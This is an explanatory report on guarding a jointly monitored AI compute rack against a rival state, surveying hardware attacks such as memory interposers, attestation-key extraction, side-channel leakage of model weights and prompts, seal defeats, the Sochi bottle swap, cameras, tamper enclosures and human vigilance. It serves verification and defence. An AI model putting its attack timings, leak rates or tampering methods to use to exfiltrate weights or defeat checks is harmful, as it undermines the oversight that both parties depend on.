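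A program can exploit a software flaw to steal a key without changing anything the guards can see. Shen and Qin demonstrated this in 2026 on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors to support the company's current type of protected machine. AMD derives attestation keys from a root secret inside the chip by applying a one-way calculation repeatedly. Older firmware receives a result from later in this sequence, which can't be used to work out the keys of newer firmware. Shen and Qin used a flaw disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the security processor, then extracted the root secret. With that secret, an attacker can forge an attestation for any firmware version, including one that fixes the original flaw.

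The attack requires control of the host's software and firmware, which an administrator can have remotely. The researchers reported the first part of the attack to AMD in January 2026 and the second in April, and AMD issued a security notice about the first. They showed the attack only on AMD's Milan processors, so newer ones may resist it.

On Intel's protected machines, an attacker who controls the host software can also work out a user's prompts without stealing a key or decrypting memory, by observing the pattern in which a language model's program accesses that memory. On a shared rack, the attacker would target B's secret questions. Joint approval of the host software would help more against this attack than another guard.

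**Signals through walls and cables.** Electronic equipment gives off radio waves and sound, and its power use varies slightly. Hidden software or hardware can control these signals to send data to a receiver outside the cage without changing how the rack looks to the guards. In experiments collected by MIRI, ordinary memory chips sent 100,000 bits per second through a 15-centimetre concrete wall, and software that varied a processor's power consumption sent about 1,000 bits per second along a power line. Purpose-built ultrasonic devices sent more than 17 million bits per second through about six centimetres of steel, but someone would have to hide them in the rack first.

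How long a secret takes to leak at these speeds depends on its size. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, contains 560 billion bits. MIRI calculates that copying it at 5,000 bits per second would take more than three years. At the concrete-wall speed it would take about 65 days, so a week-long test could leak roughly a tenth of the model. B's questions are much smaller, and one megabyte of text would take a little over two hours even at 1,000 bits per second. A 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second at that speed, and if the host had recorded A's encrypted transfer, the key might be enough to decrypt the weights.

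MIRI proposes metal enclosures, electrical filters, sensors and jamming to drown out hidden signals, with surprise inspections by teams from different organisations who watch each other. It estimates, from three weeks of research and without having built a system, that the materials would cost less than 1 per cent of the price of the computers they protect. MIRI also assumes that a cheating host must avoid being caught even once, and it accepts a slow leak of a few thousand bits per second. These assumptions don't suit A and B well, because a thief who already has the weights may not mind being caught, and a slow leak is enough to expose B's questions.

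**Power and cooling.** The host's power and cooling equipment is outside the cage. If the host warms the cooling water, the GPUs may slow down or stop, and if it cuts the electricity, the test ends. The guards beside the rack would see the result but not the cause. Such interference is mainly useful for delaying a test or interrupting one that is going badly. It is probably too crude to produce the precisely timed faults described earlier, because the rack's own power supplies smooth out disturbances. If each state had its own sensors on the electricity and water lines, it would at least have evidence of interference, and backup power inside the guarded area would allow an orderly shutdown.

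### The attacks compared

The table assumes that the pair can recognise an unapproved part and never leaves the open rack unwatched. Its judgements are inferences from the published attacks, since nobody has tested a mixed pair against those attacks.

| Attack | Access needed | Stopped by a competent pair? | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening interposer (WireTap, TEE.fail) | An open server, a device at a memory module and control of the operating system | Yes, if they notice the device | A device fitted before delivery |
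| Redirecting interposer (Battering RAM) | Limited access to the motherboard | Yes, if they notice the device | The device can pass start-up checks and act later |
| Altered memory module (BadRAM) | A chance to alter or replace a module | Yes, during repairs | An altered module looks normal; updates must be in place |
| Induced faults in the security processor | Equipment connected to the board during start-up | Yes | Possibly no mark afterwards |
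| Debug or management port | A cable to the port, or a network connection | Yes for a cable, no for a network | Ports that are not properly locked |
| Removal of memory | An open server | Yes | Low if the memory is encrypted and the rack is wiped first |
| Swapped processor or tray | An open rack and a matching part | Yes | A pre-arranged swap in the supply chain |
| Forged attestation | A key stolen from any suitable machine, and control of the network route | No | Low if both states check chip IDs, unless the guarded machine's own key was stolen |
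| Parts altered before arrival | The factory, warehouse or delivery route | No | High for a few well-hidden devices |
| Software flaw | Control of the host's software or firmware, possibly from a distance | No | New flaws, and old ones that no update can repair |
| Leaking signals | A sender in the rack and a receiver nearby | Only if they find the sender | Questions and keys leak much faster than weights |
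| Interference through power or cooling | The host's supply equipment | No | Delayed or interrupted tests |

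## What can happen in a few unobserved minutes?

A competent mixed pair can stop most attacks that require touching the hardware if it never leaves the open rack unwatched. But people turn around to find a tool, cameras fail and the power goes out. These lapses can create observation gaps, which are periods when one side's staff cannot see the hardware while someone else can reach it. The damage a gap allows depends partly on its length and partly on its timing.

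### Before, during and after a test

Before a test there is nothing on the rack to steal, so the guards may be tempted to relax, but this is the best time to plant a device. Suppose B's technician gets a few minutes alone with an open tray on Monday morning and fits an interposer beside the memory. The test starts that afternoon and runs for a week, and the technician never has to come back because the device operates without them. The guards outside the cage also end up protecting the device, since they keep out anyone who might open the tray and find it.

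During the test, the processors hold A's decrypted weights and B's questions. An unobserved gap is then more tempting to a thief, but harder to use without earlier preparation. To install a device beside the memory, a thief would normally have to switch the tray off, and both states would see it stop responding. It would be easier to plug a cable into a port or hide a radio receiver close to the rack. Someone who had planted a device earlier could also return to adjust it.

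After the test, a planted recorder without a transmitter still holds whatever it collected, so its owner has to retrieve it. A few unobserved minutes give the owner a chance to do that and to remove any evidence of tampering. MIRI uses the example of a flash drive smuggled in and out to show how direct access defeats every other barrier. Cankaya points out that a design has to cover how to secure each stage of the equipment's life as well as the finished installation.

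### The race against the clock

An attack succeeds undetected if the attacker finishes while unobserved and no later check finds the change. The unobserved period has to cover all the on-site work, from opening the seals to closing up again. Cankaya notes that attackers can rehearse beforehand, in secret, on replicas of the equipment, and would attempt only the attacks that had proved reliable.

Fitting a TEE.fail device takes about three minutes, according to the press figure. Opening and restoring two typical seals at 43 seconds each (the median time in the largest seal study described below) would bring the total to nearly four and a half minutes, and the locks on the cage and rack would add more. During a repair, however, the pair has already opened the locks and seals, so three minutes might be enough. Gaps in observation are therefore most dangerous while authorised people are working.

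An attacker can also spread the work over several gaps, for example by photographing a seal on the first visit, making a copy at home and fitting the copy on the second visit. A rule that ignored gaps shorter than four minutes would allow this.

The race can be written as a product of probabilities:

chance of success = chance that the gap is long enough × chance that each later check misses the change

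Suppose one gap in ten is long enough to tamper with the hardware, the seal inspection misses half of all tampering, and an inspection inside the trays misses a fifth. The chance of tampering undetected is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1 per cent per gap. These numbers are invented, and multiplying them assumes the checks fail independently. A skilled attacker would choose a device that could pass both inspections, so the real chance could be higher.

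### How small risks add up

A gap that is unlikely on any one visit becomes likely over many visits. If q is the chance of a usable gap per entry and N is the number of entries, the chance of at least one usable gap is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With a 0.2 per cent chance per entry and 500 entries:

1 − (1 − 0.002)^500 = 1 − 0.998^500 ≈ 0.63

So there is about a 63 per cent chance of at least one usable gap, but someone still has to be ready with a device when it comes. A host that can create gaps, for example by staging a distraction, doesn't need to wait for one.

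How quickly A and B would reach 500 entries depends on how they guard the rack. In a staffed room with a shift change every eight hours, the pairs would make 500 entries in about five and a half months. In a locked room, a week-long test needs one entry at the start and one at the end, so ten tests a year would mean 20 entries, plus perhaps two for repairs. At that rate, the chance of a usable gap in a year would be about 4 per cent, and 500 entries would take almost 23 years. Opening the cage less often helps more than better training, which might halve the risk per entry but would only reduce the total risk over 500 entries from 63 to 39 per cent.

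The 0.2 per cent is an assumption, and A and B would find it hard to measure the true figure. After 500 entries without a gap, they could be 95 per cent confident only that the rate was below about 0.6 per cent. To show that it was below 0.2 per cent, they would need about 1,500 entries without a gap, so most of their evidence would have to come from rehearsals on a dummy rack. The formula also treats entries as independent, but gaps would probably cluster, because a badly trained pair makes the same mistake each time.

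### Spot checks on a single rack

If guards can't prevent every gap in observation, inspectors can look for what someone did during one. Inspecting a random sample takes much less work than inspecting everything, and it works well in a large data centre. MIRI gives the usual formula: if a fraction p of the devices is altered and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one altered device is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

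If a cheating host has altered 1 per cent of the 18,000 trays at a site, inspectors who open 300 trays, fewer than 2 per cent of the total, have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered tray. The host must alter many trays to gain much, and each one adds to the risk of discovery.

A and B have one rack with 18 trays, and a thief may need to alter only one. If inspectors open six trays at random, they have a one in three chance of opening the altered one. They would have to open 17 to have a better than 90 per cent chance. MIRI's formula gives 29 per cent for six trays, which is slightly too low because it treats the stock of trays as unlimited. These figures assume that the inspectors recognise the alteration when they see it.

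Repeated checks make inspectors more likely to find the device, but often too late. If they open six random trays after each test, the chance of missing it five times in a row is about 13 per cent, and by the fifth check the thief may have had the weights for weeks.

Sampling might still deter a thief who expected a severe penalty if caught. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography under which cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the expected gain. With a one-in-three chance of detection, the penalty would have to be more than three times the gain. An agreement could perhaps impose such a penalty for a minor breach of the rules, but a penalty greater than three times the value of a leading AI model is harder to imagine.

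A and B would therefore do better to open every tray. At half an hour per tray, this would take nine hours, which is practical for one rack but not for a thousand. Besides X-rays and dismantling, MIRI describes two quicker kinds of inspection. Inspectors can look at the outside of equipment or measure it with instruments, which hardly disturbs the machine. They can also open a server, which requires switching it off but can reveal undeclared parts such as an extra drive.

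The survey leaves open whether even destructive inspection favours the inspector or the attacker. After a short gap, though, inspectors probably only need to open the trays, because someone with four minutes can install a small circuit board but can't rebuild a chip.

### How long seals last

Inspectors are meant to use seals to decide whether they need to open anything. The best evidence on seals comes from the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, which spent years defeating them.

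*Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, by Johnston and Garcia, reports on 94 types of seal, from adhesive tape to electronic devices, most of them in wide use. A seal counted as defeated only if someone could get past it without leaving evidence that the normal inspection would detect. Their team defeated all 94, using 132 different attacks that needed only cheap tools and supplies. The attacks took one well-practised person 4.3 minutes on average, and ranged from three seconds to 125 minutes. One person could carry the equipment for any of them, and in some cases it fitted in a trouser pocket.

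*Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) added 198 seals to the programme. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) then summarised 393 attacks on the 244 seals the team had studied most closely. The fastest attack on each seal took 1.4 minutes on average, with a median of 43 seconds. The earlier average of 4.3 minutes also included slower attacks on the same seals, so the two averages are not directly comparable. The team had not yet found a seal that required a high-tech attack, even among those used in nuclear applications.

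More expensive seals were hardly better. An extra dollar on the price added about 0.3 seconds to the time an attacker needed.

The study's weakness is how the team decided that an attack had worked. The team proved only 7 per cent of the 393 attacks in rigorous blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals. Another 7 per cent passed a more informal test. For 52 per cent, the users accepted after a demonstration or briefing that the attack would work, and for the remaining 34 per cent the team relied on its own judgement. Some of those attacks might have failed against an alert inspector. The team later moved to Argonne National Laboratory and presented results for the same 244 seals there, so the Argonne figures do not independently confirm the earlier ones.

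Johnston thought that 60 per cent of the attacks had simple and inexpensive countermeasures, mostly changes in how people fit and inspect the seals, and that another 27 per cent had feasible but harder ones. He recommended that inspectors learn the likely attacks on the exact seal they use and practise on tampered samples. A and B could do this easily, since they would have few inspectors and few types of seal.

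He also proposes an "anti-evidence" seal, which stores information at installation and erases it the moment it detects tampering. An ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of an opening until an inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to hide the damage or fit a counterfeit. On A and B's rack, each state could put a secret random code in its own seal. An intruder who opened the rack would erase the code and would not know what to put back. Inspectors would have to report the code, so they could not claim to have checked a seal without doing so. Johnston's team had built nearly two dozen prototypes, but it was assessing its own invention. MIRI suggests making copying difficult in another way, by setting parts in clear resin with reflective particles and recording the particles' pattern.

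Seals are still worth fitting because they are cheap and slow an attacker down. But an attacker left unobserved for five minutes could defeat most of the tested designs.

### The sealed bottles at Sochi

Russia hosted the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi and ran the laboratory that tested the athletes for drugs. The samples were in glass bottles with uniquely numbered caps, which the manufacturer advertised as tamper-proof, according to the Sports Integrity Initiative, a news site. Foreign experts worked in the laboratory, which made the analysis hard to falsify, so the hosts replaced the urine beforehand.

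Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, investigated for the World Anti-Doping Agency and published two reports in 2016. He describes the exchange as follows:

1. Protected athletes photographed the numbers on their sample bottles, and officials passed the numbers to Grigory Rodchenkov, the laboratory's director.
2. Around midnight, when no one else was in the room, a member of staff passed the bottles through a hole in the wall to a room outside the secure area.
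3. An officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, took the bottles away and returned within about two hours with the caps removed. He had a pass to the building as a plumbing engineer for the maintenance contractor.
4. Rodchenkov's team poured in clean urine that the same athlete had given months earlier. They added salt or water to match the density recorded when the athlete gave the sample.
5. They replaced the caps and passed the bottles back through the hole. In the morning, the day shift analysed the samples as usual.

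The hole was near floor level, and staff kept it covered during the day, according to Jefferson Public Radio (2016). Rodchenkov estimated that the team had swapped 100 samples. No Russian athlete tested positive at the Games.

Much of this account depends on Rodchenkov, who took part in the scheme and later left Russia. The Sports Integrity Initiative reports that Russia's Investigative Committee, a state body, rejects his testimony. But the physical evidence supports him on the main points. McLaren's expert examined 11 bottles chosen at random from a group of suspect samples and found tool marks inside all 11 caps. A London laboratory found that 6 of 40 urine samples contained far more salt than a healthy body produces. Among the 44 samples examined for McLaren's second report, the bottles of 12 medal-winning athletes had marks on them.

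The International Olympic Committee (IOC) then commissioned a fuller forensic study in Lausanne, which prioritized 127 bottles (IOC, 2017). The head of the study needed two months to work out how someone could open and close the bottles, according to the skiing news site FasterSkier. The IOC's own inquiry confirmed systematic manipulation during the Games, according to its *Sochi 2014 re-analysis and investigations*.

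The bottles were much stronger than most of the seals tested at Los Alamos. If opening them took up to two hours, a short gap in observation would probably not have been enough. But the host knew when the foreign experts went home, so it had the whole night to work. McLaren also reports Rodchenkov's evidence that the FSB watched one of the international observers to warn the team if he visited at night. The tampering then went undetected for years because the marks were inside the caps, and nobody had reason to examine them under a microscope until Rodchenkov talked.

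Leaving the rack unattended in a locked room could repeat the mistake made at Sochi, where the outsiders trusted the seals while they were away and the host had planned the building around their absence. Unlike at Sochi, guards from both states would stand outside A and B's room day and night. But a host that owned the next room could drill through to the hall where the rack stands, out of the guards' sight and without leaving a trace in the door records. The space around the cage would help only if each state had its own view of the walls and floor. The escorts would also have to stay with the host's engineers on even the most harmless job, since the FSB officer at Sochi posed as a plumbing engineer.

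### Cameras

Cameras can cover the hours when nobody is in the room. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider the seals and round-the-clock cameras used in nuclear monitoring fairly simple to adapt, and note that data centres usually have cameras already. This suggests that both measures are practical, but doesn't show how often cameras catch tampering.

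A camera that works 99.9 per cent of the time is not working for almost nine hours a year, which is long enough for any attack described so far. If two such cameras failed independently, both would be down at the same time for only about 32 seconds a year. But if both run on the host's electricity, one switch can turn them off together. Each state therefore needs its own battery for its cameras and its own place to store the pictures.

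Each state could place a small lamp in view of its own camera and flash it in a random pattern, so that an old recording played in place of the live picture would show the wrong pattern. A more capable attacker might edit the live pictures in transit, so the camera would also have to digitally sign them.

During a repair, a wall camera may record little more than the technician's back. The footage can confirm that two people were present, but it is a poor way to tell whether the technician fitted one part or two inside a tray. The second technician has to be close enough to see how many parts go in.

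### Tamper sensors and enclosures

A stronger approach is to make the cabinet itself detect an intruder. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne describe several ways for a sealed enclosure to detect tampering. The paper is part of a proposal known as flexHEG, which would put AI chips in such enclosures with a second processor that checks how their owner uses them.

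One type of tamper sensor is a fine conductive mesh embedded in the enclosure's walls. A circuit constantly measures the mesh's electrical properties, which change if someone drills through it. Another type uses radio waves, which bounce around inside a closed metal box in a pattern that depends on everything in it, so an object pushed in from outside should alter the pattern. Petrie and Aarne cite a prototype that researchers had tested only with metal probes. Metal disturbs radio waves strongly, so the tests are weak evidence that the sensor would detect a plastic or glass tool. On a working rack, moving fans and flowing coolant might also change the pattern and cause false alarms.

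Other sensors can detect unusual temperatures, voltages, lasers or radiation. A battery keeps them working if someone cuts the power. Petrie and Aarne recommend spreading several sensors around the enclosure, each able to raise the alarm, so that an attacker can't disable the whole system by attacking a single spot.

When the sensors detect an intrusion, the enclosure erases its secrets and keys. Speed matters because an attacker may try to cut the circuit that does the erasing. Active sensors can respond in milliseconds. Another method derives the key from the physical properties of the enclosure, so damage to the wall makes the key impossible to reconstruct. This method needs no battery, but producing the key may take seconds.

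Some flexHEG designs would also destroy the chips with a voltage surge or a burst of heat. These designs are meant to stop an owner from breaking a promise about future use. A and B mainly need the secrets erased, so they can leave the hardware intact.

An enclosure should also send a regular signal that all is well, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, so that a missing signal counts as an alarm. This would stop an intruder from hiding a breach just by cutting the cable.

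Enclosures of this kind already protect small cryptographic devices. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four products from IBM and Private Machines had the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for such equipment. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. Neither company publishes much about its defences, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the devices would withstand an attack by an intelligence service.

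A rack is also much harder to enclose than a small device. A current AI chip can give off up to 1,200 watts, so a rack of 72 could produce about 86 kilowatts. Coolant has to carry this heat through the enclosure wall, and each opening for it is a possible way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the inner coolant in a closed loop that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall.

Repairs are another problem, because ideally nobody would ever reopen the enclosure. Spare trays would postpone the first repair, but when they ran out, A and B would have to break the enclosure open and build another.

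### Can an enclosure replace the guards?

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) call for enclosures that resist tampering even by highly motivated states, which they hope will eventually be possible. They are confident that some version of the whole system is feasible, but accept that early versions may have to compromise on security.

Cankaya assumes continuous physical monitoring instead, because he doubts that full assurance against tampering will come soon, "if ever".

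The two sides are closer than they appear. Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available now, and say that the cost per device is difficult to estimate. Baker and colleagues say that researchers still have to design and manufacture tamper-proof server enclosures. The hope for flexHEG therefore concerns what a large research effort might achieve, while Cankaya wants something that states could install within weeks or months. His view is a judgement rather than a test result, but it is the safer assumption for A and B on present evidence.

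The flexHEG case for simpler, tamper-evident enclosures also depends partly on the number of chips. Petrie and Aarne argue that even if someone can defeat an individual seal or enclosure, doing so on a large fraction of the chips in a data centre without detection would be difficult. Spot checks work because of the same advantage of scale, which A and B don't have because a thief who defeats their one enclosure can reach every chip in the rack.

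An imperfect enclosure is still useful if guards are nearby, because it only has to take longer to defeat than the longest unobserved gap anyone is likely to get. An enclosure that held out for an hour would fail in a building the host controlled all night, as at Sochi, but could be adequate where guards from both states would notice an intruder within minutes. Before trusting the enclosure, A and B would need to measure how long it holds out by paying specialists to attack copies of it.

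### What to do after a gap

The safest rule is to treat any gap as a breach, whether or not anyone seems to have used it. American nuclear units already report a person left alone beside a weapon without waiting for evidence of tampering. For A and B's rack, the recovery would go roughly like this:

1. Whoever notices the gap calls a stop, and each state records when it last had a clear view of the hardware.
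2. The rack saves its results and erases its secrets and keys, as it does before a repair.
3. A mixed pair checks the seals and opens all 18 trays.
4. The pair replaces any part that it can't clear. After a long gap this may include processors that look untouched, because someone could have extracted an attestation key without leaving a mark. Both states remove the old chip IDs from their lists.
5. The rack produces a new attestation and passes a test with known answers. Only then do A and B send their secrets again.

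The whole process might take two days. Since the fastest seal attack at Los Alamos took three seconds, the rule can't safely exempt short gaps. But the rule would be unworkable if every blink or blocked view stopped the test. The definition of a gap avoids this. If B's technician looks away while B's camera still has a clear view of the open tray, there is no gap because B can still see the hardware. There is also no gap if A loses one of its two cameras while the cage is locked and the other camera still shows every side.

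Erasing the keys protects only data that nobody has copied yet. If the states discover on Friday that a camera had been showing an old recording since Tuesday, someone may already have copied A's weights, which no later precaution can recover, and B may need to replace its questions. If the inspection then finds a planted device, neither state can rely on any result produced since the last full inspection.

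A state could also abuse the rule to stall a test, for the same reasons that it might abuse the wipe switch. Its technician could block a camera and call it an accident, or a host could switch off the lights, without touching the rack or admitting that the delay was deliberate.

A state gains more this way if the finished work is discarded. Suppose a test needs seven days of computing, someone causes a gap after every three days of computing, and each recovery takes two days. If the test has to start again each time, it will never finish. If the states keep the saved results whenever the inspection finds nothing wrong, the test takes 11 days. Keeping them carries some risk, because the inspection might have missed something, but discarding them would let either state block the test indefinitely.

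The agreement can also make each state responsible for gaps in observation caused by its own staff or equipment, whatever the reason, with penalties like those for wiping the rack. If one of the two states hosts the site, it would also be responsible for power cuts. These rules give both states a reason to buy good cameras and spare batteries, but one state could cut the other's camera cable and let it take the blame, so each would have to run its cables where both could see them.

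Some gaps would still have no clear cause. To make them easier to investigate, Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system beforehand and learn which false alarms are common. The recovery rule lets the rack restart before an investigation finishes. But a patient state could cause a few unexplained faults and gain two days from each, so the agreement would also need a limit on unexplained delays.

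## Will the second person notice?

If B's technician has a clear view of the open tray, there is no observation gap, but the technician may still miss a wrong act. The technician may stop looking, for example to read a checklist while a colleague swaps a part, may look straight at the new part without registering it, or may see it clearly and mistake it for a normal component. Rest and discipline can help a technician keep looking, but they don't teach what a memory module should look like.

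The best evidence on these failures comes from radar operators, radiologists, nurses and airmen. Rival technicians at a computer would differ from all of them, mainly because they would expect each other to cheat.

### Attention on long watches

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He asked volunteers to watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial, one step per second. The volunteers, some of whom watched for two hours, had to report each time the pointer skipped a step, which happened about a dozen times every 20 to 30 minutes.

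Shalev writes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that Mackworth's volunteers missed many more of the clock's skips after the first half-hour and did not recover while the watch went on. A 30-minute break restored their performance completely. Telling some volunteers to be especially alert during a supposed period of danger made no difference.

Interruptions and feedback worked better than warnings. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call, a rest or telling people their results could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes reduced it markedly.

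Replacing one tray might take the pair less than an hour at the rack. Inspection after an observation gap is a bigger problem, because opening all 18 trays at half an hour each takes nine hours. If the pair worked straight through, they would open nearly all the trays after the point when Mackworth's volunteers began to miss skips. A tray gives the watcher more to look at than a blank dial, so attention might fade more slowly, but it could still fade over nine hours.

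Psychologists still disagree about why detection declines. Watchers may become less able to tell a signal from its background, or more reluctant to report something doubtful. Klein and Feltmate add that some may look away or daydream. Hemmerich and colleagues cite recent experiments in which reluctance and lapses of attention explained the decline more reliably than a loss of perception.

Technicians' reluctance to call a stop could be a serious problem. Suppose B's technician, late in the day, glimpses an unfamiliar edge of metal under a memory module. Calling a stop would annoy both governments, and it would be embarrassing if the metal turned out to be a bracket. The agreement should therefore let technicians stop a repair or inspection when they are unsure, without penalty and without having to justify it on the spot. The rack has already erased its secrets by then, so a ten-minute stop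 does little harm.

### Looking without seeing

Simons and Chabris (1999) asked people to watch a video and count how often players in white shirts passed a ball. About half the viewers didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a visible but unexpected object while concentrating on something else. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, review similar research on doctors. (Simons is one of the review's authors.)

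Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) tried the experiment on 24 radiologists, who searched five sets of CT scans for small growths in the lungs. In the last set, the researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average growth. Twenty radiologists missed it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and that eye tracking showed 12 of them had looked directly at it. All 25 participants without medical training also missed it.

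Radiologists can also fail to report an abnormality that, unlike a gorilla, has medical meaning. In a later study, 50 radiologists looked for lung growths on scans that also showed a large breast mass, and 33 of them did not report the mass.

Giving the watcher another job can make them more likely to miss something. In an experiment that Hults and colleagues describe, surgeons watched a video of an operation in which someone had left a swab near the edge of the picture. The swab was noticed by 16 of the 34 surgeons who only watched, but by only 3 of the 39 who also had to count the movements of two instruments. Both groups nearly always noticed a stray suture in the centre. A technician who is counting screws at the rack might likewise see what a colleague's right hand is doing but miss what the left hand is doing.

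These results probably exaggerate the danger in one respect, because inattentional blindness concerns unexpected objects and B's technician comes to the rack expecting sabotage. Hults and colleagues also caution that many of the medical studies don't clearly separate inattentional blindness from other reasons for missing something.

A study of brain scans is a closer comparison. In routine readings, specialists missed lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60. B's technician should therefore do much better with a list of specific devices to look for than with an instruction to watch for anything odd.

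The list has a drawback, because people tend to overlook unexpected objects that don't resemble what they are looking for. A technician searching for an extra circuit board could miss a cable in a maintenance port. A and B couldn't easily solve this by recruiting unusually bright people, because a meta-analysis of 38 articles, which Hults and colleagues cite, found little connection between standard measures of cognitive ability and noticing the unexpected.

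### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. Westbrook, Li and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in an Australian children's hospital (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, 2020). Reviewers who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with patients' records to find errors.

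The hospital's rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Only 36 of these, or 1 per cent, had an independent check, in which the second nurse verifies the drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. Another 92.5 per cent had what researchers call a primed check, in which one nurse gives the other information that might influence the check, for example by saying "that's five millilitres, isn't it?" The remaining 6.5 per cent had an incomplete check or none.

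Double-checking doses did not clearly reduce errors. Where the rules required a double-check, the odds of an error were 11 per cent lower when one was done, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

Nurses double-checked about a quarter of the doses for which the rules left the choice to them, and the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for the doses they double-checked. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have decided that a check is worthwhile. More careful nurses may also have chosen to check more often, and the two explanations are hard to separate in an observational study.

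The study is strong evidence that a required double-check can become a formality, but 36 cases are too few to judge independent checks. A simulation by Douglass and colleagues (2018) is more encouraging. They planted errors for 43 pairs of nurses and randomly assigned the pairs to a single check or a double-check. With a single check, 9 per cent caught a wrong dose, compared with 33 per cent with a double-check. For a wrong drug, the figures were 54 and 100 per cent. The two groups handled different drugs, which may explain part of the gap.

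Later studies suggest why nurses cut the check short. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms and the lack of a second nurse hindered double-checking. Nurses also skipped checks that seemed unnecessary. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, describes the second check as "performative at best". One nurse said of a familiar dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

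In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation published in December 2025, hospital staff identified or avoided a median of six of eight planted errors and hazards. But they completed a median of only one of the seven items in the double-check.

A mixed pair would have less reason than two nurses to trust each other's work, but it could still slip into primed checks. If A's technician holds up a module and reads out its serial number, B's technician may hear the expected number and agree without reading it. B's technician should read the number from the part, write it down, and only then compare it with the approved list and with A's record. B's technician should count parts in a tray the same way. This takes a few more minutes, and B's technician has to do it while the other technician's hands are off the hardware.

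Differences in rank can also weaken the check. Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. A junior technician from B might likewise hesitate to question A's chief engineer, particularly in A's own building, so the two states should send people of similar seniority.

### Six warheads at Minot

On 29 and 30 August 2007, the US Air Force flew six nuclear warheads from Minot in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana without knowing it. A bomber was supposed to carry cruise missiles without live warheads. *Nuclear Command and Control*, which wrongly dates the flight to October, lists the checks that should have caught the mistake:

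- Handlers in the storage area had to check the missiles against a schedule, but the schedule was out of date.
- The ground crew should have waited for that inspection to finish before moving any missiles, and didn't.
- The crew should also have looked through small glass windows in the missiles to see whether the warheads were real, and didn't do that either.
- The driver called in the missiles' identification numbers to a control centre, where nobody checked them.
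- The navigator inspected the aircraft before take-off but didn't look at the wing that held the live missiles.

The aircraft then stood unguarded in Louisiana for nine hours before a ground crew found the warheads. They had been missing for 36 hours.

Most of these people would have understood what they saw if they had looked. A mistake had also become harder to notice because the base had changed how it marked nuclear missiles. Staff had once used orange cones and several placards, but by the time of the flight they relied on a single sheet of paper, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*.

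Adding more checks would not necessarily have helped. If five people each miss an error one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 times. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that the whole unit has stopped checking because everyone relies on everyone else, the chance of missing the error is at least 1 in 100, about a thousand times higher. *Nuclear Command and Control* reports that the airmen at Minot had replaced the official procedure with their own informal checklist, which is the kind of shared cause that makes several checks fail together.

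Outside inspectors had not corrected the problem. Larry Welch, a retired general who led an investigation for the Defense Department, told senators that nuclear inspections had become too narrow over time to show whether units were ready (*Nuclear Inspections Lacking*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). The US Air Force's *Blue Ribbon Review Report on the 2007 Minot Incident* (2008) attributed waning expertise to declining nuclear experience but judged the safety and control of the weapons sound. The Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management, which Defense Secretary Robert Gates appointed in June 2008, described a more serious erosion of focus, expertise and discipline.

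In October 2013 the Associated Press reported that the Air Force had twice that year caught missile crews leaving the blast door of an underground launch post open while one of the two officers slept. The officers were allowed to take turns sleeping, but only with the door closed, so that an intruder could not reach the launch equipment and codes. With the door open, the post's security depended on the one officer who was awake.

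These cases show that people can neglect even the most serious checks once they become routine, but not how often that happens, because a check that works usually leaves nothing to report. Nobody outside the Air Force can say how many wrong missiles crews stopped before take-off, or how many doors stood open without anyone finding out. The Minot mistake came to light because the warheads were on an aircraft where someone could find them, whereas a thief who copied A's weights would leave nothing missing.

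### What a technician could see in an open tray

An interposer of the published type should raise its memory module slightly above the neighbouring ones, and a recording device also needs a wire, some storage or a transmitter. Someone who regularly services these trays would have a fair chance of noticing the extra height or the wire. A guard whose training covers doors and intruders would probably notice neither.

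That judgement is based on the device's shape, not on an experiment, and it would hold only if the technician can see the slot. In a liquid-cooled tray, metal plates and hoses cover much of the board, and removing them would lengthen the repair and risk a leak.

An intelligence service could make detection harder by building the interposer into a counterfeit module of normal height. The technician might then be unable to tell the difference even with a perfect view. The same problem arises with a substituted board that has the right labels and came from the same production line, and with a BadRAM-style altered module.

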